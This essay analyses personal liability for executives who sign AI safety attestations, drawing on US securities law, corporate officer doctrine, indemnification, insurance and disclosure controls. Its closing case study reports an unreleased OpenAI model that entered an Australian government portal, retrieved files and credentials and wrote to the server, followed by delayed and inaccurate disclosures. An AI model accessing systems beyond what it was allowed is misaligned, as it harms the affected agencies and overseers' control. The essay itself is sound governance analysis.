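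The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the gap in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors false statements that his boss had supplied. The Court held by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, that someone who knowingly passes on false statements with intent to defraud can violate the other parts of Rule 10b-5 without having made the statements. This extended primary liability beyond the makers of false statements, as JD Supra explains. But Lorenzo wrote directly to investors, whereas the head of testing deceived only the chief executive. An AI law should therefore expressly prohibit anyone from knowingly giving a signatory false information or hiding a material result from one.

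### Liability unless the signatory investigated

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of shares or bonds can sue everyone who signed the company's registration statement if it contains a material falsehood or omission. Buyers do not have to prove that a signatory was dishonest or even careless.

The company has almost no defence. An officer or director can escape liability by proving due diligence, which means that after a reasonable investigation they had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true and complete. What counts as reasonable is judged by how a prudent person would manage their own property. The standard is lower for sections that rest on an outside expert's authority, such as audited accounts, where a signatory needs to show only that they did not believe the section was false and had no reasonable ground to.

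A federal court in New York applied these rules strictly in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, had sold bonds using a registration statement with serious errors. One director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board only weeks earlier and relied on other directors' assurances about the business. The court held that he had not investigated enough to escape liability for the unaudited parts of the statement, although he could rely on the auditors for the figures they had certified.

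Section 11 would make all three chief executives liable. Each would have to produce evidence of the questions they asked, whereas under Rule 10b-5 an investigator must find evidence of the chief executive's state of mind.

A drafter who borrowed this standard would have to decide who counts as an expert. An outside evaluator who ran tests and published the results might be comparable to an auditor, but the company's own head of testing is not. If the head of testing counted as an expert, the chief executive could avoid questioning the person who knows about the twentieth test.

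### The responsible corporate officer

An officer can be guilty under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without signing or stating anything. The Supreme Court established the doctrine's modern form in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over adulterated and misbranded shipments but could not reach a verdict on the company. The Court upheld his conviction because the food and drug law did not require proof that he knew of any wrongdoing. The Court reasoned that consumers could do little to protect themselves, so the law put the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

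In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what such an officer has to do. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, FDA inspectors found rodent droppings throughout a Baltimore warehouse. In March 1972, they found that conditions there had improved but some food was still contaminated.

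After the FDA sent a letter about Baltimore, Park consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the local manager was already dealing with the problem. Park testified that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts.

The Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew of the contamination or took part in it. He could not easily defend himself by saying that he trusted his staff, because the Philadelphia letter had already warned him that his system for delegating sanitation did not work, and most of the people responsible for sanitation in Philadelphia also had that job in Baltimore.

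The doctrine does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The officer must offer some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it. The majority allowed that a chief executive might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but it didn't follow that he was unable to keep rats out of 16 warehouses. By the same reasoning, the head of an AI developer who can't watch thousands of automated trials can still ensure that every result reaches the people who write the report.

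The doctrine is also limited to certain laws. Courts have used it mainly for food, drug and environmental offences, under statutes that protect the public from physical danger. A legislature that wanted it for AI attestations would have to write it into the statute.

The fairness objection is that the state may punish someone who did nothing morally wrong. The appeals court in Park's case thought due process required proof of some "wrongful action", such as gross negligence. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment. Park was fined only $50 a count, though the law allowed a year in prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives under the same doctrine.

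Justice Potter Stewart's dissent made a narrower objection, to the jury instructions. He accepted that an officer with a duty of care could be guilty of breaching it, which he called the "language of negligence". But the trial judge had told jurors only to decide whether Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation, without explaining what that meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to convict Park if they concluded that he was guilty. An AI law could meet his objection by listing what a signatory must do before signing, so that jurors would not have to define the duty themselves after a disaster.

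### Duties to the company and fines abroad

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to oversee the business. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and must not consciously ignore its warnings. The claimant has to show bad faith, so directors are not liable for ordinary carelessness.

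In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, have oversight duties. Shareholders claimed that David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court rejected the argument that the claim should be dismissed because only directors had such duties. An officer's duty normally covers their own area of responsibility, though they may have to pass on a sufficiently serious warning about another area. A head of safety would therefore have to act on the engineer's email, and a finance chief who received it might have to forward it.

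Officers owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. If the chief executive's false report misleads a hospital and somebody then uses the model to attack it, the hospital can't sue the chief executive for breaching them. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company, and shareholders may have little reason to sue if the false report made the company money.

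Some countries let a regulator fine individuals along with the company. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets regulators fine the people directly responsible for a serious violation up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a time. In 2022 the country's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Chinese administrative law generally does not penalize people who can prove they were not at fault. British financial regulators can also hold individuals liable for failing to take reasonable steps.

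### The three chief executives compared

Each of these standards would need adapting before it could apply to a safety disclosure. The table covers a case in which a legislature has adapted them and the failed test is material.

| Standard | Knew of the failed test | Ignored the email | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906, higher level | Guilty if they also knew that signing was illegal | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
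| Section 906, lower level | Guilty | Guilty only if wilfully blind | Not guilty |
| Rule 10b-5 | Liable | Probably liable as reckless | Probably not liable |
| Section 11 | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsible corporate officer | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, unless powerless to prevent the omission |
| Delaware oversight duty, owed to the company | Liable | Liable if they ignored it in bad faith | Liable only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system |

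The strong attestation changes the last column because the signatory also states that they questioned the testers. A chief executive who never questioned them knows this is false, even without knowing about the twentieth test. If the criminal penalty covers the whole attestation, it applies to this executive for knowingly signing a false statement. A legislature can therefore punish an officer for lying about having made an inquiry without making carelessness a crime.

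### Rewards for not asking

Tsetis wants consequences for AI executives who release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. His list covers the chief executive who knew and the one who ignored the email, but it doesn't clearly cover the one who never asked, who may have had a well-funded safety team and heard no warnings from it.

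A knowledge standard gives that chief executive a reason to stay ignorant. An officer who asks and learns of a failure has to report it, which may delay the launch. Let *D* be what the delay would cost the officer personally, while *p* and *L* are again the chance of proof and the officer's resulting loss. If carelessness is enough for liability, a purely selfish officer will ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. The chance that a test failed drops out of the comparison, because neither cost arises unless one did. (This ignores the time it takes to ask, and assumes that an officer who learns of a failure reports it.)

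If the delay from asking would cost the officer $500,000 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty for not asking must exceed $5 million to make asking worthwhile. Under a pure knowledge standard, an officer who doesn't ask faces no penalty, so no penalty for knowing falsehoods is large enough to encourage asking. A heavier one may even discourage it, because it makes learning of a problem riskier for the officer.

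Defenders of a knowledge standard make a strong case for reserving prison for officers who knew their disclosures were false. A criminal conviction condemns someone as a wrongdoer, and a chief executive who failed to question a capable team did something much less serious than one who lied. Knowledge is also easier to define than reasonable care. But these arguments don't show that other officers should avoid a fine or a ban from office.

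Under strict liability, an officer gains nothing by not asking questions, but can be punished even after asking all the right ones. Suppose staff use another AI system to grade the twenty network tests, and the chief executive reads every result before signing a report that lists nineteen successes and one failure. Six months later, researchers discover that the grader misses partial break-ins and that the safeguards held in only sixteen tests. The report was false when the chief executive signed it, but nobody at the company could reasonably have known.

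Such mistakes are likely in a young science. If officers are personally liable for them, the careful ones may refuse to sign, and those who stay may insist on vaguer reports. A developer can reasonably bear strict liability for leaving a recorded test out of a list, since the record is in its own files. It is much less fair to make an officer personally liable because a respected testing method turned out to be wrong.

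### Negligence with a defence of documented inquiry

A middle course would make the signatory liable for careless falsehoods but protect one who can show a proper inquiry. A civil penalty clause might read:

> A signatory is liable for a false or incomplete attestation unless they prove that they reasonably believed it was true and that, before signing, they made a reasonable inquiry, recorded it at the time and resolved any warning they received.

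This resembles section 11, except that the signatory needs a record made at the time, not just a convincing recollection. It also gives individuals something like the exemption that California and New York already give companies for reasonable, good-faith statements.

The chief executive who knew of the failed test is liable whatever the file contains, because they did not believe the attestation. The one who ignored the email is liable because they never resolved the warning, and the email is evidence against them. The one who never asked is liable because they have no inquiry to document. In these three cases, the clause gives the same results as section 11 and almost the same as the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

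The clause differs from the *Park* doctrine when the head of testing deceives the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive requests the full list of tests, compares it with a sample of the original records and finds no discrepancy, because the head of testing has deleted the twentieth record. Under *Park*, a jury might still convict if it thought the chief executive could have built a system that prevented the deletion. But the clause gives the chief executive a good defence, and the head of testing would be liable under the separate ban on deceiving a signatory.

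The defence would also protect the chief executive whose team used the faulty grader, provided the team had checked the grader in a way that seemed adequate at the time. If a staff member had questioned the grader's results, the file would need to show how the company resolved the question.

The most obvious danger is that companies will produce the file without making the inquiry. Lawyers could draft a standard list of questions, subordinates could answer "yes" to all of them, and the chief executive could sign fifty pages without reading them. TSB's Abarca had a written assurance from his supplier, but it did not protect him because the supplier still had work to finish. The defence should therefore depend on the quality of the inquiry. An officer who asked only "Are we comfortable with the results?" would have a record of an inquiry without having asked which tests failed.

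What counts as reasonable should also depend on past failures. A chief executive whose company omitted a failed test from its previous report is in much the same position as Park after the Philadelphia letter, and can't simply accept another assurance from the same team. A first-time signatory with no warning signs could rely more on the team's word, but should still see the list of tests.

Another objection is that courts would judge officers with hindsight. After a model has helped someone attack a hospital, a court may think that any question the chief executive failed to ask was obvious. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a minimum set of questions in advance. An officer who had asked them all, checked the answers and pursued every warning would be presumed to have made a reasonable inquiry. The regulator would have to update the questions often, and the presumption should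 not protect an officer who knew about a danger that the questions did not cover.

A negligence standard also does little to deter an officer who intends to lie, because they may gamble that nobody will find the missing test. A legislature can combine the civil clause with a crime, based on the lower level of section 906, for officers who sign an attestation knowing it is false. The chief executive who never asked would then face a civil penalty for the incomplete list, and could be prosecuted only for falsely stating that they had asked.

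## Making the penalty reach the signatory

If a court fines a chief executive $5 million for a false attestation, the executive may not have to pay any of it. The company can often reimburse the executive, and an insurer may cover some of what the company can't. The executive would lose time and reputation, but the money would come from shareholders or the insurer.

### What a Delaware company can pay

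An exculpation clause in a company's charter cancels certain personal liabilities in advance. Delaware extended these clauses from directors to officers in August 2022. Such a clause would do little to protect a signatory, because the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 273* (2022) covers only liability "to the corporation or its stockholders", so a charter can't cancel a fine owed to the state or damages owed to a hospital.

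Even in shareholder suits, exculpation covers carelessness but not disloyalty or bad faith (Alston & Bird, *Recent Amendments to the Delaware Code*, 2022). It also doesn't protect officers when the company sues them or shareholders sue on its behalf (California Corporate & Securities Law, *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?*). The Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog lists the job titles that qualify, including president, chief executive and chief financial officer. A head of safety isn't on the list and would qualify only by being one of the best-paid executives named in the company's public filings, or by agreeing in writing to accept legal papers as an officer.

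Indemnification, the company's payment of an officer's costs and penalties, matters much more. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) allows a company to pay an officer's legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful.

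The chief executive who never asked about the twentieth test was careless but probably acted in good faith, so the company could pay the whole fine. It is less clear whether the one who ignored the engineer's email acted in good faith. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) quotes a 2005 Delaware ruling on Disney that treated "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities" as a lack of good faith. Reading a warning and doing nothing might meet that description.

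The chief executive who knew of the failure shouldn't be indemnified, but might be, because a settlement doesn't create a presumption of bad faith, and directors who aren't parties to the case, or lawyers they appoint, usually judge the officer's good faith. At a company whose founder controls the votes, those directors may owe their seats to the officer they are judging.

A company can also pay an officer's lawyers while the case continues, provided the officer promises to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. The Delaware Court of Chancery has called this "essentially simply a decision to advance credit", according to Potter Anderson's *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions*. If the officer wins, the company must normally cover the legal costs.

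### Insurance and the limits regulators set

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers legal costs, settlements and damages. Delaware allows a policy to cover liabilities that the company may not reimburse. In a 2004 industry survey that Black and colleagues cite, every listed company that responded had D&O insurance, and 98 per cent of companies had policies with no deductible for individuals. Whether a policy also covers a fine depends on its wording and on the law that imposes the fine.

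Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit. But in many policies the fraud exclusion applies only after a final ruling in the underlying case, so an officer who settles before then stays insured. The chief executive who knew about the twentieth test therefore has a strong reason to settle before a court decides what they knew.

The SEC has tried to make individuals pay some damages and penalties themselves. It considers company reimbursement of section 11 damages contrary to public policy, but it doesn't object to insurance against them. Settlements avoid the issue because defendants routinely deny wrongdoing. When Black and colleagues wrote in 2006, the SEC had a stricter policy on civil penalties and would settle only if the individual paid the penalty personally.

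Whether a company can reimburse an officer can depend on what the settlement calls the payment. When six Xerox officers settled with the SEC for $22 million in 2003, the company reimbursed $19 million and paid their legal costs. Only the remaining $3 million was in fines that Xerox couldn't reimburse. An AI law should therefore stop a developer from reimbursing anything an officer pays the state over a false attestation, whatever the settlement calls it. Most public companies promise to indemnify their directors as far as the law permits, so the ban would also limit those promises.

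### How often individuals pay

Black and colleagues looked for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director (one with no management job) of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal costs. Public records rarely show where settlement money came from, so the researchers also interviewed people at 91 law firms, eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. They found 13, although investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

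Ten of the thirteen cases involved a failure of oversight, and in nine of those ten the company was insolvent. The largest payment, $24.75 million, came from twelve directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. The researchers may have missed a few confidential payments, but payments would be common only if they had missed hundreds. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a companion study of several countries, found that directors elsewhere also rarely pay, although the laws differ greatly.

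Most signatories would be officers, who are easier to blame than outside directors because they run the business and prepare its statements. But Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, found that officers rarely paid. Investors named the chief executive as a defendant in 93 per cent of class actions filed between 2006 and 2010, but officers contributed to only 2 per cent of the settlements. The median contribution was $600,000 and the largest was $30 million. In cases filed from 2000 to 2005, officers contributed to about 5 per cent of settlements.

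Whether individuals pay towards a settlement depends heavily on the company's solvency. In a guest post on the D&O Diary, a blog about executives' insurance, Klausner and Hegland reported that individuals paid in 11 per cent of settlements when the company was bankrupt and 3 per cent when it was solvent. An officer of a thriving AI developer would therefore be among the least likely to pay.

These figures come mostly from investors' suits, where the claimants want money and usually get it from the company or its insurer. A regulator may care more about punishing the person responsible. Klausner and colleagues compared 65 pairs of cases in which investors and the SEC pursued the same defendants over the same conduct. In 60 of them, the SEC imposed a financial penalty or a ban from office, but an officer contributed to the investors' settlement in only five of those. An attestation law would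 probably reach few officers if it relied on private suits and more if a regulator enforced it. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone later reimbursed the defendants for the SEC's penalties.

### Calculating the expected penalty

The chance of proof has two parts, so an officer's expected penalty is:

> chance of detection × chance of a finding of liability once detected × sanction

An officer holds $1 billion of shares in an AI developer, and leaving the twentieth test out of the report raises their value by 1 per cent, a gain of $10 million. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone detects the omission and a 10 per cent chance that an investigation then ends in a finding of liability. The fine is $5 million, the same as the maximum under section 906. The expected fine is 0.30 × 0.10 × $5 million, or $150,000.

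| Change | Detection | Liability | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | $5 million | $150,000 |
| The regulator inspects test logs | 60% | 10% | $5 million | $300,000 |
| The officer must attest to a full list of tests | 30% | 50% | $5 million | $750,000 |
| The legislature raises the fine | 30% | 10% | $50 million | $1.5 million |
| All three of these changes | 60% | 50% | $50 million | $15 million |
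| Detection and liability are certain | 100% | 100% | $5 million | $5 million |

No single change in the table makes honesty the more profitable choice. With a fine of $5 million, even perfect enforcement would leave a dishonest officer $5 million better off. If the legislature changed only the fine, it would have to exceed $333 million to make honesty pay more. Making all three changes would be enough, but only if the officer pays personally. If the company reimbursed the same share as Xerox did, the officer's expected cost would fall from $15 million to about $2 million.

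A head of safety who owns $5 million of shares gains only $50,000 from the omission, so the original expected fine of $150,000 is enough to deter them. A fixed fine can therefore deter the subordinate while hardly affecting the founder, who has more power over the release.

Tying the fine to the gain would help. The top tier of SEC civil penalties that Black and colleagues describe was the greater of $100,000 per offence or the person's financial gain. But even a fine equal to the $10 million gain would have an expected cost of only $300,000 at the original odds. To deter the officer, the fine would have to be more than 33 times the gain.

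The example probably overstates the temptation. If the officer keeps the shares and their price falls back when the omission comes to light, the expected gain is $7 million. The 1 per cent rise is also an assumption, and one failed test might not affect the share price at all. But the officer might gain far more if reporting the test would delay a major release. The penalty has to outweigh this private gain, not the harm to the public, which could exceed everything an officer owns.

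### Prison, bans and licences

A company can reimburse an officer for a financial penalty, but it can't serve a prison sentence for them. At the original odds, prison would outweigh the $10 million gain if the officer considered it as bad as losing $333 million. Many people with a billion dollars might consider it that bad. But prosecutors have to prove a knowing falsehood beyond reasonable doubt, so a conviction is less likely than a finding of civil liability. If the probability fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the officer would have to consider prison as bad as losing about $1.7 billion, which is more than the shares are worth.

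A ban from office needs less proof than a conviction, and the company can't easily reimburse the officer for it. It could end the career of a salaried head of safety, but a founder with $1 billion of shares would keep them and their votes. A ban should therefore cover any role with influence over releases or safety disclosures.

The SEC can ban people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of public companies, but it has to show that they are unfit, including that they are likely to repeat the misconduct. Black and colleagues found only one outside director whom the SEC had sought to ban over a failure of oversight, Rudolph Peselman of Chancellor Corp., who accepted a permanent ban in 2005. An AI law could make a ban easier to impose by setting a fixed term for anyone who knowingly signs a false attestation, without requiring proof that they are likely to do it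 again.

An accountant or lawyer who signs carelessly can lose their licence, but the head of safety at an AI developer usually doesn't have one. A legislature could create an equivalent by requiring a regulator to approve signatories, as British regulators approve senior bank managers. The regulator could then withdraw approval from someone who signed carelessly, without having to prove a crime.

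### Taking back pay

American securities law has two rules for recovering executives' pay, known as clawbacks. Neither requires the executive to have done anything wrong.

Under Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses, other incentive pay and profits from selling the company's securities that they received in the 12 months after it released the false accounts. The law doesn't specify whose misconduct counts. In August 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company's misconduct was enough, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose Misconduct Triggers SOX 304*.

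The later rule, Rule 10D-1, doesn't require misconduct by anyone, and Mayer Brown (2022) describes its recovery of pay as "no-fault". The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* explains that a listed company must adopt and follow a policy for recovering pay or risk losing its listing.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who repays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All current and former executive officers |
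| Trigger | A restatement caused by misconduct | A restatement that corrects a material error |
| Must the officer be at fault? | No, according to the Ninth Circuit | No |
| Amount | All incentive pay and profits from share sales over 12 months | Incentive pay over three years, but only the excess over what the corrected accounts would have produced |

Rule 10D-1 also bans the company from reimbursing the executive for the loss. But the rule's text doesn't mention insurance, as National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) points out. An AI law should explicitly ban company-paid insurance for the same loss.

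A false transparency report wouldn't normally lead a company to restate its accounts, so neither rule would cover the missing twentieth test. A legislature could instead apply the penalty when a company publicly corrects a material error in a safety disclosure, or when a regulator finds that a correction was needed. The size of the penalty would then matter a great deal.

Suppose the officer with $1 billion of shares sells $100 million of them in the year after the report. If the shares cost almost nothing, nearly all of that is profit. A rule modelled on section 304 would reclaim it without proof of the officer's fault, so the expected loss would be roughly 30 per cent of $100 million, or $30 million, which is three times the gain. The officer could avoid most of the loss by not selling for a year, but would then risk the truth coming out before the sale.

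A rule modelled on Rule 10D-1 would reclaim much less. It would cover incentive pay but not a founder's original shares, and it would take back only the part of a bonus that the false figures produced. An executive would keep that excess if nobody noticed the omission, and would otherwise be no worse off than if the report had been honest.

It would be unfair to take a year's profits from a chief executive who made a proper inquiry but whose head of testing had deleted the record. The chief executive still has little claim to keep the excess that came from the false report. A legislature could recover that excess from every signatory and reserve the larger amount under section 304 for those who were careless or dishonest. Calculating the excess would involve guesswork, but the SEC already lets companies use estimates when a bonus depends on the share price, provided they disclose their method.

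### Whether good candidates would refuse

Opponents of personal liability argue that capable people will refuse to sign, or will demand much higher pay. Some evidence supports them. Black and colleagues report that fear of liability has long been a leading reason people turn down board seats, and warn that too much fear can make directors excessively cautious. In a companion policy article, they suggest there are good reasons to leave outside directors with almost no personal liability.

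The fear of liability was out of proportion to the risk, since so few directors had paid. This partly supports the opponents, because even a penalty that courts rarely impose could deter candidates. But a chief executive, unlike a part-time director, can order staff to produce the test records and delay signing until they do.

Companies should need to pay officers only modestly more to take on this liability if the law protects those who make a documented inquiry. If a careful officer had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of wrongly receiving a $5 million fine, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year. Even someone who hated risk would probably accept it in exchange for a raise equal to a small fraction of an AI executive's pay. If mistaken findings were common, though, good candidates would be right to turn down the job.

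Higher pay agreed in advance doesn't cancel the deterrent either. An officer who receives an extra $500,000 a year gets it whether or not the attestation is true, and still loses $5 million if a court fines them that amount. A special bonus after the fine would cancel the deterrent, so the law should treat it as a banned reimbursement.

### Which protections can stay

Companies should still be able to pay for a signatory's legal defence. Without that help, an innocent officer might settle because a trial would cost more. Two outside directors of Ramtek, a computer graphics company with no D&O insurance, paid their own legal fees and a combined $300,000 to settle a securities suit. Black and colleagues think settling looked attractive because a trial would have cost them more.

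Insurance for damages owed to victims can also stay, at least when the officer was only careless, because it gives a hospital that was harmed a better chance of being paid. Removing it might reduce the number of suits. D&O policies have historically excluded pollution claims, and a legal treatise that Black and colleagues quote suggests this may help explain why so few people sue directors over pollution.

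Neither an insurer nor the company should be allowed to pay the officer's fine. For a careless officer, the legislature could limit the fine to a share of annual income, as the British regulator did with TSB's Carlos Abarca, so that it wouldn't bankrupt the officer. An officer who knew the report was false should face a larger fine and, after a final ruling that they knew, have to repay the legal fees the company advanced.

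## Preparing to sign: the process behind the signature

An officer who may have to pay a fine personally has good reason to learn what the company's records contain before signing, and depends on the company's disclosure controls to get the relevant facts.

eCFR's *Controls and procedures* contains the rule that obliges American listed companies to maintain such controls. The SEC introduced the term in August 2002, soon after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, according to KnowledgeLeader's *Examining Governance Responsibilities Associated With Disclosure Controls and Procedures*, a guide for managers. The controls should ensure that the company records, processes, summarizes and reports the required information on time. They should also get it to senior managers, including the certifying officers, early enough for them to decide what to disclose.

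The SEC distinguishes disclosure controls from internal control over financial reporting, which is meant to make accounts reliable. An AI developer needs an equivalent of both. Even if its test log is perfect, a failed test result might never reach the people drafting the report.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the report with 40 claims is in draft three weeks before the model's release. The drafters first settle the list of claims, numbering each one and recording the exact version of the model it describes. Anyone who later changes the text or the model has to reopen the affected claims, because otherwise a sentence added the night before release would go unchecked.

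A coordinator then assigns each claim an owner, a named person who can explain why it is true. The owner of claim 17, on the network tests, should be the head of network testing, not the communications manager who wrote the sentence.

The owner links the claim to the original test records. Claim 17 has nineteen records behind it, and all nineteen match, so it passes.

The coordinator finds the omitted test in the next step, which is to collect failed tests and dissent. They export every network test from the log and look for each one in the report. The export has twenty records, and one is missing from the report. The coordinator also asks the testers which tests they stopped early, which results never reached the log, and which claims they would refuse to sign themselves. If an engineer mentioned the failure only in a chat message, the export will have just nineteen records, all of them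 in the report, and these questions are the best chance of finding the omitted test.

The coordinator keeps all of this in a claims register. Five of its 40 rows might look like this:

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Problem found | Action before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Staff tested the version that the company is releasing | Head of engineering | Version numbers in the test log | Three tests used last week's version | Repeat the three tests |
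| 17. The safeguards held in 19 tests of network intrusion | Head of network testing | 19 test records | The log has a 20th test, which the safeguards failed | Report the failure and its conditions |
| 23. An outside evaluator found no serious biological risk | Head of biological testing | The evaluator's letter | The evaluator had only four days with the model | State the time limit |
| 31. The test machines could not reach the internet | Head of infrastructure | A contractor's assurance | Nobody had tried to connect | Try it from every machine |
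| 38. The company judges catastrophic risk to be low | Head of safety | A written risk assessment | One of four reviewers disagreed | Describe the disagreement |

Each owner now signs a sub-certification, an internal statement that the signatory will rely on. A weak one would be "I know of nothing that makes the report inaccurate." The head of network testing could honestly sign that while believing a safeguard failure was too minor to mention. A better one would be "We began twenty network tests. The safeguards failed in one, and I have reported every disagreement I know of to the coordinator." This describes the work itself and can be disproved using the log.

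A disclosure committee then meets to settle the disputed rows. KnowledgeLeader recommends such a committee to oversee the process and a standard reporting package for each unit's managers. FindLaw's *Proactive Planning Key to Effective Disclosure Controls and Procedures* suggests giving the committee a written charter. At an AI developer, the committee might include the heads of testing, security and legal, and at least one person whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

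Some developers have a body that could take on this job. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which oversees the company's rules on dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The group would need the register as well as the risk assessment, because judging whether a report leaves anything out is a different task from judging whether safeguards are good enough.

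The committee also has to decide which weaknesses in the process it must report to the signatory. The SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency* (2007) defines a significant deficiency as less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. By analogy, if staff lost two test results in June, the committee should tell the signatory even if neither result would have changed the report, because the next lost result might.

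Most companies consider disclosure committees important for certification, according to EY's *Unlocking the potential of disclosure committees*. EY sells advice on the subject, and a company can value its committee for reasons other than accuracy, such as legal protection. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, explains that a committee's procedures help officers show that they made a meaningful inquiry. That protection depends on the paperwork, so a committee can provide it even if it finds no errors.

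### Briefing the signatory

The chief executive should meet the people responsible for the difficult claims, see the failed tests and hear from the reviewer who disagreed. A summary that begins "39 of 40 claims verified" would leave out the unverified claim, which most needs a decision.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a decision-maker has understood such a briefing. They worry that staff can now use AI to produce polished safety documents that no human properly understands. Under their method, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that they understand enough to make the decision and giving evidence for this.

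For each part of the safety argument, the decision-maker says whether they can explain and defend it themselves or are deferring to someone else. Deferring is acceptable if they can say why they trust that person. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, the chief executive might not know how the software grades the network tests. This gap would matter little if staff had checked every grade by hand, but a great deal if nobody had.

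Barrett and colleagues also suggest having the decision-maker defend the argument without help from an AI system, and asking whether awkward facts or dissenting views have disappeared from it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a book-length argument about AI risk. They found that the method was usable and that it improved the analysis, but they have not yet tested whether the exercises reveal how much a real executive understands.

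The chief executive then checks that nobody has edited the final text since the briefing, and signs it. Somebody still has to watch for facts that would make the attestation wrong, so the coordinator can keep the register open and send every new incident or retest to the owner of the claim it affects. If claim 17 turns out to be wrong, the company corrects the report and records when it learned of the error.

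### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model researching spending on medicines got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used documents released to the Australian parliament, and from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

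| Date | What happened | What an honest officer could have attested |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model entered the portal | "I know of no unauthorized access. This is how far we have searched for it." |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | "A model entered a government system. We are still finding out what it took." |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at the agency that runs the portal | The same, with each finding marked as provisional |
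| 16 September | OpenAI published six reports of other incidents | "These are not all the incidents we know about." |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologized publicly and gave more details | "Our email of 10 September was wrong about credentials." |

For up to 55 days, an officer could have signed the first statement without lying. An unqualified statement that no model had broken into an outside system would have been false, and so would a statement that the company's controls brought every such incident to the officer's attention.

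The company knew of the unauthorized access by 12 August at the latest, but whether a particular officer knew would have depended on whether the security team had a duty to tell them. Without that duty, an officer could have signed "I know of no unauthorized access" on 20 August and believed it. Under a disclosure control, the signatory would have received the security team's finding the same day, with a list of any published statements it contradicted.

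According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". There was some reason to wait, because a hasty report can be wrong and cause needless alarm.

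But the delay didn't produce a correct report. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this and described the incident as "low impact". By 28 September, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An officer who had signed the email would have needed to correct it before other people relied on it.

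OpenAI's September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also needed an addition. It listed four affected government bodies. Four days later the company disclosed another, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). That disclosure would have made "These are the only four" false, but not "These are the four we have found so far."

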